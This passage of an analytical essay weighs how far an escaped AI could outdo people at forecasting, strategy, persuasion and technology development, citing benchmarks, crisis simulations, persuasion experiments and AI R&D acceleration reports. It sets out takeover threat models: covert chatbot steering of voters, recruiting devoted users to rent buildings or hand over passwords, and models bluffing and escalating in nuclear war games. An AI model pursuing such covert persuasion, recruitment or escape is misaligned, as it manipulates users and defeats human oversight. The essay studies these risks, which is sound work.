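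ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100. Harford reports 68.9 for a typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. But the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and the AI systems are now answering different ones. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the institute adjusts for difficulty but concedes that the adjustment gets less reliable over time. Hatch, whose company Good Judgment sells superforecasting, rightly says in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that claims of AI superiority are only hypotheses until both sides answer the same questions at the same time.

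ForecastBench also takes some of its questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and tells the AI the current price. A system that repeated the price would look like a skilled forecaster. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that, after allowing for the number of comparisons, none of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard, including the superforecasters' median, had clearly beaten the price they were given. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw.

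There is some evidence that AI can add information that the market consensus lacks. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report from Bridgewater AIA Labs, describes a system that was less accurate than the market consensus, but combining its forecasts with the consensus was more accurate than using the consensus alone.

So Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events has held so far. *AI is Not Normal Technology* treats their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be, which is premature for forecasting. They expected teams to be harder to beat than individuals, and in the fairest team comparison AI has only drawn level. But the contests are an imperfect test of the prediction, because many of the questions had nothing to do with geopolitics (one asked how many cars Tesla would deliver).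 De Neufville also says top forecasters already use AI for research, so AI may account for some of the human forecasters' performance.

The prediction was based on the view that skilled people are already close to the limit. If so, the bots' scores should level off near zero. We would expect the rise from −20 to about zero in roughly a year whether or not scores can go much higher, so the next few rounds will be more informative than all the earlier ones.

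### What better forecasts would be worth

Forecasters may well be close to the limit of accuracy on some questions. A 2010 study co-written by Daniel Reeves found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models of American football and film revenues by only 3–6%. Scott Alexander, who discusses the study on Astral Codex Ten, replies that sport is a poor guide because leagues deliberately keep teams evenly matched. He gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best people.

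He also guesses how good AI forecasting could get, using a scale on which an average person scores 0, the best AI forecasters about 30, professionals about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. Each guess assumes that AI's eventual lead over the best people will match some other lead. He then considers what probability such an AI would give, on average, to events that did happen and that a good prediction market had put at 50%. The last column is a further calculation.

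| The lead that AI's would match | AI's ceiling | Average probability it gives to events that happen | Even bets it would win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets over simple statistics | 56 | 54% | 64% |
| The best forecasting team over other professionals | 65 | 56% | 67% |
| Chess programs over the best players | 85 | 62% | 74% |

Even the lowest of these ceilings, an average of 54%, would allow a valuable lead, at least until others noticed and prices moved. Suppose an AI is well calibrated, meaning that things it calls 64% likely happen 64% of the time. It gives a probability of 64% to half of these events and 36% to the other half. Among the events that happen, it will have given 64% to about 64% of them and 36% to the rest, which averages 54%. If it always bet at even odds on the side it thought more likely, it would win 64% of its bets. These ceilings are very rough guesses, as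 Alexander admits.

Strategy also needs conditional forecasts, which these contests mostly leave out. A finance minister, for example, wants to know what will happen to inflation if the government raises taxes. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year before Alexander's November 2026 post, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. Good scores on ordinary questions may therefore exaggerate how well AI can choose between plans.

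People and AI also forecast badly when something unusual is happening. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one in September. One miss proves little, but Alexander says forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. An AI planning a takeover would also have to predict the effects of new technology, with few similar cases to learn from.

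### Simulated crises and negotiation

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London studied strategy against opponents who react, something forecasters in a tournament don't face. He had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a side's chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only that side.

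The models bluffed without being told to, and reasoned about what their opponents believed. Claude won 8 of its 12 games against other models, GPT-5.2 won 6 and Gemini won 4. In games without a deadline, Claude won every time and GPT-5.2 lost all 4 of its games. With a deadline, GPT-5.2 won 6 of 8 games (75%) and Claude won only 33%. The samples are tiny, but such a large swing makes it doubtful that one number could describe a model's strategic ability.

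Hidden intentions, reputations and accidents make this game more like a real crisis than chess is. But each model chose from a fixed list of actions and didn't have to win over generals or voters. And because no people played, we can't use the win rates to judge whether any of the models is a better strategist than a person. Payne cites a 2024 study in which Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers described the scenario, but neither finding shows that they were better strategists.

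In Payne's most worrying result, none of the models ever chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw, however badly the game was going, and threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. If an AI out of control behaved like this with real weapons, its poor judgement could make the loss of control catastrophic, even if it didn't surpass people at strategy. However, a reckless system would be less likely to hold on to power afterwards.

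The best-known early test of AI in negotiation was Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make private agreements and then all move at once. In 2022 Meta's system Cicero played 40 games online against people and finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. Payne notes that an earlier system had already reached superhuman performance in versions of the game without communication, which suggests that talking was then the harder part for AI. Cicero uses language far less well than today's models, so its result is mainly of historical interest.

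Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros later ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a very simple form of bargaining, and collected nearly 32,000 decisions by language models. Google's Gemini exploited opponents who cooperated, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even with opponents who took advantage of them. A model that is so easy to exploit would be poorly suited to taking over the world, though developers could probably change this with training. The game also doesn't test whether a model can work out what is up for negotiation and whether the other side can deliver, as real negotiators must.

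### Running a business

An AI system with a long-term plan has to keep working on it through months of distractions. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes how the company Andon Labs tests this. An agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It orders stock, sets prices and haggles with suppliers, and it has to deal with late deliveries, customers who demand refunds and some suppliers who try to cheat it. Its score is its bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five attempts.

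Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy for running a vending machine would earn about $63,000, and Epoch AI says that even the top models earn only a small fraction of that. This is much worse than AI's forecasting results, even though the task sounds easier. But the $63,000 is an estimate, not the average result of people who took the same test.

The simulation rewards patience and consistency more than brilliance, and so does much of real strategy. A real company would also face competitors that studied its methods, and it might grow into new markets. Andon Labs has made its tests somewhat more realistic. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven physical vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, where AI agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and could pay Andon Labs staff to do the physical work. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026), a talk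 by one of the company's founders, describes the project's expansion into cafes, shops and radio stations, whose records can be turned into repeatable tests. The customers are real, but they are not trying to take the business away from the agent, whereas an AI trying to hold on to power would face people trying to stop it.

### What a large lead would look like

To show that AI could outdo everyone who might resist it, an experiment would have to compare AI working alone with a skilled human team using the same AI. Hatch's conditions for a forecasting match are a good start: the same questions, starting time, information and scoring rules, and enough questions for a meaningful result. The number needed depends on the size of the lead. Metaculus's spring comparison, with 99 questions, had a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. Reducing that to one point would take about 1,300 similar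 questions. A large lead is much easier to detect. The professionals' 20-point lead in 2025 was visible with only 93 questions. If AI alone beat a team using the same AI by 20 points, one round would probably be enough to show it, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would clearly have failed.

Even that would be a result about forecasting, so a similar match should test strategy directly. The Forecasting Research Institute already uses Freeciv, a free game modelled on *Civilization*, to study causal forecasts, because researchers can return to a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. They could use the same method to give AI alone and a team with AI the same positions. They should also vary the time allowed. If AI won easily with a minute per turn but not with a day, its advantage would be speed, which would matter in a cyberattack but much less in a dispute lasting years.

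The most useful measure of AI's advantage in strategy might be the size of the handicap it can overcome. Astral Codex Ten points out that when AI first beat the world chess champion, an extra pawn was enough to give people the advantage again. AI can now give away about 2.4 pawns. An escaped AI would also start at a disadvantage, with far less money, land and equipment than the rest of the world. If AI could beat strong teams that had the same AI while starting with half their resources, that would be evidence of a large advantage in strategy. If it could win with a hundredth of their resources, people would have much less reason to rely on their head start.

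## How much political influence AI could gain

An AI system that started with little money, land or equipment could try to make up for that by getting people to help it, which takes political influence. Researchers have measured persuasion better than any other part of political influence, and in typed conversations AI is now more persuasive than trained people. It is much less clear how much power that would bring.

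Becoming twice as persuasive wouldn't make an AI system twice as powerful, because political influence also depends on other resources. Suppose a company wants to stop a new tax. It could convince two million voters that the tax is a bad idea and still lose, because those voters care more about hospitals and the next election is three years away. It could instead find out which member of the finance committee is undecided and offer to build a factory in that member's district. This might work without changing any voter's mind, but it takes information, access and money. An AI system could use persuasion to get these, for instance by talking a donor into contributing or an assistant into arranging a meeting.

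### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments so far on AI persuasion. In these experiments, 76,977 adults in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. In a typical version of the experiment, they ended up 9.4 points closer to the AI's side than people who had no such conversation. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

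The number of facts, or apparent facts, a model used mattered most. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and telling models to concentrate on information worked better than telling them to use stories or moral appeals. Size mattered less. Using ten times as much computing in training added about 1.6 points, so on that trend it would take roughly 800,000 times as much to double the typical effect. Changing how models were trained was a much cheaper way to make them more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies, which raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Highly persuasive AI is therefore unlikely to stay in the hands of a few large companies.

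Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. It also found no clear benefit from interaction, whereas in the larger British experiments a conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message.

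The most persuasive models were also less accurate. Fact-checking rated 81% of all claims accurate, but when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to focus on information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimate that an AI designed for maximum persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. But lying didn't seem to be what persuaded people, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate and no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims. If so, an AI trained never to lie could still be very persuasive, as long as it could find enough true claims to support its side.

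### Against trained persuaders

Early comparisons between AI and people gave mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the disagreement to differences in context. The results are clearer in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which covers newer models and much better human opponents. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win a £1,000 prize. All effects are in points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something non-political:

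| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching didn't significantly improve the debaters' results, even though it let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what the AI would have written in their place. When the researchers estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 debaters and online workers, none was higher than the AI's.

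AI can outperform people in this kind of persuasion, but its advantage seems to come mainly from speed. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When limited to human length and speed, the AI only tied with the coached debaters, so it apparently argued no better than they did but could say more in the same time. Reading 294 words aloud takes about two minutes, so AI's lead might well be smaller in speech, which is how politicians and lobbyists do much of their work.

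The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

### Voters, and people who didn't ask

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek et al., 2025) tested whether AI could persuade voters around real elections. In 2024, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They knew it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the AI's candidate rose by about 2–3 points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of that increase remained a month later. It puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

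The share of people who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a conversation with the pro-Harris AI, and the share for Trump rose by 1.4 points after one with the pro-Trump AI. The effects were larger in Canada in 2025, where support rose by 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre. When the researchers told the AI to avoid facts, Poilievre gained only 2.5 points. In Poland, the share who would vote for Rafał Trzaskowski was 9.5 points higher among people who talked to the AI supporting him than among those who talked to the AI supporting his opponent. Support for a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs moved by more than ten points. AI probably had less effect on the American presidential race because most voters had already made up their minds about Trump.

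All these people had agreed to talk about politics with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when people haven't. They built their own chatbot, recruited 3,160 people from three American states and gave them four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

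Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If answers to one survey question were votes on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden effort would have shifted 1% of votes and the open conversation 21%. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Passing mentions also had little effect. The third of users whose earlier chats had offered the most openings had more than twice as many conversations that mentioned basic income as the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded.

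Users still noticed. They rated the chatbot as more biased than the unmodified one and were less willing to keep using it.

### From an effect to votes

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, or about one in seven people in the world. To see how much political influence such reach might give an AI, suppose a country has 100 million voters and 30% of them use the same chatbot every week. Suppose also that the chatbot favours one candidate, which it can do in two ways.

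In the open version, people ask about the election and the chatbot argues for its candidate. Assume that, a month before polling day, a tenth of users have one such conversation. That share seems plausible because Velez and colleagues cite figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would average 0.4 about elections over two months. Assume also that the conversation has the 2.1-point effect that Lin and colleagues measured for Harris, and that a third of the effect lasts.

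In the hidden version, the chatbot steers all its users until polling day, so the example assumes that the effect doesn't decay. It uses the one-point effect from the basic income experiment, which already allows for users who never saw a relevant message. Both versions assume that opposing messages cancel half the gain.

| | Open persuasion | Hidden steering |
|---|---|---|
| Voters it applies to | 3 million | 30 million |
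| Effect | 2.1 points | 1 point |
| Votes gained at first | 64,000 | 300,000 |
| Votes left on polling day | 21,000 | 300,000 |
| After opposing messages | 11,000 | 150,000 |
| Share of all votes | 0.01% | 0.15% |

Hidden steering has a smaller effect on each person but wins about 14 times as many votes, because it applies to ten times as many people and doesn't stop. But the one-point figure is very uncertain, with a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect could be zero or more than 500,000 votes. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few people hold firm views on it, and they would expect smaller effects in a prominent election.

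Either total could decide a very close race. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about six million. Even 0.01% of six million is 600. But few elections are that close, so an AI with these powers could occasionally tip a result but couldn't count on it. If another chatbot with the same reach supported the other candidate, their effects would roughly cancel out. Hidden steering is harder to counter because opponents may not know about it. But it has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so auditors could find it by regularly asking the same questions and comparing the replies.

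Helping a candidate win an election would also not give the AI control over them. A politician who didn't know about the help would owe the AI nothing, and one who did know might want to get rid of such a dangerous ally.

### Advisers, companions and allies

The experiments may still miss the ways AI could gain the most influence. They measure average effects on ordinary people over minutes or weeks, while an AI seeking power might focus on a few influential people.

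Officials who use AI advisers are the clearest case of how AI could gain political influence. Hidden persuasion had little effect in the field experiment largely because basic income rarely came up. A finance minister with an AI adviser asks it about taxes and spending every day, so the AI would have regular chances to persuade. It also wouldn't need to change the minister's mind if it could decide which options the minister saw, as with the human committee choosing from an AI's shortlist. An adviser also learns who is undecided, who is in debt and who dislikes whom, which is much of the information a lobbyist pays for.

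Long relationships might also make AI more persuasive. *Artificial Influence* (2023) argues that AI systems with personal ties to their users could use them for political advertising, and that changing millions of minds directly would be much faster than waiting for people to persuade each other. The evidence so far is weak. In the basic income experiment, people who trusted the chatbot beforehand moved by 0.060 standard deviations and the others moved by 0.021, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Twelve weeks with a research project's assistant is also very different from years with an AI that someone regards as a close friend.

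An AI system that wanted human allies might recruit them mainly by finding sympathisers and giving them something to do, rather than by converting opponents. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked British adults to sign real petitions, with their names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Across two studies with 14,779 people, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The AI changed opinions mostly among people who didn't already support the cause, but it changed behaviour mostly among those who did.

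Some people already think AI should have more power, and some would do nearly anything for an AI companion they loved. If one in 100,000 users would take a serious risk for an AI, a chatbot with 30 million users could find 300 such people. The proportion is invented, but studies of average effects can't rule it out, because a sample of 3,000 people would probably include none of them. A few hundred helpers couldn't win a national election, but they could rent buildings, open bank accounts and carry equipment, which is the kind of help Karnofsky's escaped copies would need to set up a headquarters.

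Persuasion wears off over time, but that also offers less protection here, because a technician who is persuaded for only five minutes can hand over a password, while a voter has to stay persuaded until polling day.

### When people resist

In most of these experiments, participants had no particular reason to fear the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive, but we can infer little from that about how people would treat a system that had escaped its developers and was on the news. Few would chat with it for 14 minutes, the median conversation length in their first experiment. The system could pretend to be a person, although identity checks would make this harder. It could also work through its human allies, any of whom might confess.

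Rival persuaders would also limit AI's political influence. AI outperformed human debaters partly because the debaters had no AI of their own. In a real dispute, opponents could reply as quickly and with as many facts if they had AI tools they could trust. Their access to such tools depends on whether misaligned systems fail together, which matters as much for persuasion as for fighting.

Getting people to act is also harder than getting them to agree. In the petition experiments, the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation was close to zero (0.05) across 15 versions in the first study and weak (0.18) across eight strategies in the second. Focusing on information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, adding 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture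 of techniques. The eight strategies had fairly similar effects, which makes a correlation hard to detect, so the two skills may be more closely related than these figures suggest. Still, we can't assume that an AI that is good at changing opinions can also build a movement. And joining a coup is a much bigger step than signing a petition, because participants risk prison.

### Acting against one's own interests

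Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI would not meaningfully outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this. The researchers recruited 1,242 people online, most of whom took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Some quiz takers worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either a person paid for success or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

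People working alone got 70% of the questions right. That fell to 62% when a human persuader argued for the wrong answer and to 55% when Claude did. Following Claude's bad advice cost them money. A second model, DeepSeek v3, also misled people more often than the human persuaders, but this comparison is weaker because the human results came from the earlier experiment.

The quiz takers learned to trust Claude less, however. Measured by how often people chose the answer it argued for, Claude started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about one point with each question. When people remained confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, the share of its later advice they followed fell from 73% to 60%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. An AI that gave harmful advice might therefore lose people's trust quickly,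 unless it was right nearly all the time and deceived them only when it mattered.

The human persuaders in the quiz were amateurs offered a bonus, while the prediction is about trained people. The canvassers were trained, and AI still beat them: when participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the AI raised the average gift by 21p and the canvassers raised it by 7p. But giving a few pence to a good cause is hardly against anyone's interests. No experiment has yet tested trained persuaders making a request that would clearly harm the person who agreed to it.

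The prediction has not strictly failed, but the reasoning behind it looks wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor thought skilled people were already close to the limit of what persuasion can do, but in typed conversation they aren't. If experienced salespeople and an AI competed to talk people into a bad £20 bet with their own money, the AI would probably win. The quiz is little help in judging whether it could talk people into ruining themselves.

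## How fast AI could develop new technology

When an AI system changes someone's mind, most of the effect fades within months. New technology lasts longer, because a better engine design keeps working and the next designer can build on it. This is one reason people who expect a total and permanent loss of control care more about technical development than about persuasion.

New technology could also make losing control of AI more harmful. Better AI could improve all of a system's abilities, including strategy and persuasion. New weapons would let it use force without first winning over an army. New industry may matter most for making the loss of control permanent. Today's AI would soon stop working without people to run power stations, make chips and replace broken servers, but a system that could do all this with robots would no longer need them.

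How quickly AI could develop new technology depends on how much physical work the research requires. Someone looking for a better algorithm needs ideas, code and computing power, all of which an AI system can get through a network. Someone designing a better jet engine also needs metal, machine tools and months on a test stand. AI research is mostly the first kind of work, so if technical progress ever becomes too fast for people to keep up with, that will probably start in AI research.

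### What AI companies have measured

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google reported on their own progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also reported on Anthropic's progress, which it had studied with the company's cooperation.

| Company | Who analysed the data | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
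| Anthropic | METR, whose report Anthropic could redact | Rate of improvement on benchmarks | About twice the earlier rate |
| OpenAI | OpenAI | Share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents complete unaided | 46% in October, up from 23% in March |
| Google DeepMind | Google | Rate of improvement on an internal index | No significant speed-up |

METR had by far the best access to Anthropic of any outsider. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, spent 11 weeks studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. To measure progress, the team relied on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before,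 with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The doubling is therefore a best guess, and METR says it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

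METR also guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders have to take this largely on trust because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. He adds that someone looking only at released models could still argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old pace.

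The benchmarks also favour tasks that a computer can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report METR's warning that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. They also quote METR's view that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described signs that it soon might.

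Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for accelerated progress, which is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in mid-July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes a share-offering filing from early November in which Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold for accelerated progress. She thinks, from her reading of METR's report, that the company has already met it.

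OpenAI's figures measure success on individual tasks, so they are weaker evidence about overall progress. The 46% figure comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. An agent with a 46% chance of completing each task would complete five in a row only about 2% of the time, if the chances were independent, so people still have to step in often.

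An earlier OpenAI post of the same name, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), reports that over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. By mid-August, the research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of their own. But high-level planning was only a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and people still chose the research priorities. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures of activity.

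Google's result is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that using AI automatically accelerates progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), summarising part of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code. Yet the company's capability index kept rising at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The Argon model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

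A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Both statements could be true, because if good ideas are getting harder to find, AI could do a lot of the work just to keep progress steady. Kavukcuoglu also used the term loosely, to mean AI that helps people design, train and debug its successors. The October report is better evidence on speed because it gives a measured rate.

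### Discoveries that are cheap to check

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that AI can discover things the best human experts have not. In September 2026, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, an example Alexander used to show how forecasters underestimate AI. This suggests that human experts are not close to the limit of what is possible in mathematics. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because it requires no laboratory and a program can check every step of a proof written in a suitable language. If only one of 10,000 agents finds a correct proof, the program can identify it, whereas finding the one medicine that works among 10,000 proposals would require physical tests.

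AI research falls between mathematics and medicine in how easily new ideas can be tested. A computer can score a new training method automatically, but only after somebody has used it to train a model, and some improvements that work in small models work less well in large ones. Each serious test therefore uses computing power.

### Work that has to wait

The arithmetic that limited Amodei's country of geniuses applies to any project. If AI does a share f of the work s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by

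1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

If AI does 90% of the work 100 times as fast, the project goes about 9 times as fast, but if AI does only 50% of the work at that speed, the project goes about twice as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would go only 10 times as fast in the first case and twice as fast in the second.

A lot of medical work involves waiting. In a Phase 3 trial, usually the last large test before a drug can be approved, doctors have to recruit patients, treat them and then track their health. This can take years if the disease develops slowly. Even if AI had found the drug, a faster computer would hardly shorten the trial.

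As a rough example, a drug might normally need four years of laboratory research and six years of trials. If AI did the laboratory research ten times as fast, the drug would be ready in 6.4 years instead of ten. If AI did it 100 times as fast, the drug would be ready in just over six years, so the second tenfold speedup would save only about four months.

OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks in AI research. In other sciences, tools that produce hypotheses could leave laboratories with more ideas than they can test. Google Research's *A New Era of Discovery* (2026) describes one such tool, Google's Co-Scientist, a team of AI agents that propose, evaluate and refine ideas about subjects such as antimicrobial resistance and liver fibrosis.

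A longer list of untested ideas can be useful, because a scientist with 50 hypotheses and time to test five can at least choose the five that seem most promising.

### Ways round the wait

Choosing better experiments may be the most important way to get around the limit on how many can be run. A laboratory that can test 100 hypotheses a year, of which 5% turn out to be right, makes five discoveries a year. Giving it ten times as many hypotheses of the same quality would not help, because it could still test only 100. But if AI could rank the hypotheses well enough that 20% of those tested were right, the laboratory would make 20 discoveries a year with the same staff and equipment.

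Simulation can replace some experiments. It works best where scientists know the rules and a computer can apply them without much computation, as with airflow over a wing. It is much less reliable for a new drug, because nobody has a complete model of the human body. Building one would take many experiments, though they might only need to be done once.

Running experiments side by side saves time but can become expensive. Suppose an engineer has eight yes-or-no design choices to make, and each test takes a month. Testing the choices one after another takes eight months. Testing every combination at once takes one month but requires 256 prototypes. An AI system with plenty of money but little time might accept that trade, but if it were trying to stay hidden, it would struggle to build so many prototypes without raising suspicion.

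Robots would help with staffing because they could work continuously. A laboratory that people use for 40 hours a week stands idle for the other 128, so robots could run about four times as many experiments on the same equipment, although cells would still take just as long to grow.

All these methods work by raising f, the share of the project that AI can speed up. In the two cases above, raising f from 50% to 90% makes the project more than four times as fast, while making AI infinitely fast without changing f speeds the project up by only about 1%.

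The technologies that matter most here may also take less time to test than drugs do. Drug trials are slow partly because doctors have to protect patients and satisfy regulators. An AI system out of control could ignore regulators, and developing a weapon doesn't require showing that it is safe for its targets.

An AI that designed a new weapon would still need to make sure it worked. The uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima had never had a full test, because its designers trusted its simple mechanism. They trusted the more complicated plutonium bomb less, so they tested one in New Mexico first. Both bombs needed enormous factories to produce their fuel, and better calculations would not have removed that need. An AI that wanted new weapons or its own industry could save a lot of time on design and still take years to build them, unless it could take over existing factories.

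### Would computing power hold back self-improvement?

Research to improve AI needs much less construction, so the main physical limit is the computing power available for experiments. If AI did the work of a million extra researchers but nobody bought more chips, would progress speed up enormously or hardly at all?

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thinks the doubling at Anthropic already implies a very large change in how much its researchers get done. AI improves through more computing power for training and through better algorithms, which get more out of the same computing power. If each used to provide half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, she calculates that algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace.

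Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter equally and progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling progress without more computing power takes nine times as much labour. Her range for this step is four to nine times as much labour, and she raises it to perhaps ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about 12.

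Other evidence suggests smaller gains. In a May survey by METR (2026), technical staff said AI tools had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times. They also said the tools had made them three times as fast, but METR expected that figure to overstate the gain in value. The survey doesn't refute Cotra, because respondents were judging their own productivity and many would not have had access to Anthropic's strongest internal models. But it does show that estimates depend heavily on who is asked and how.

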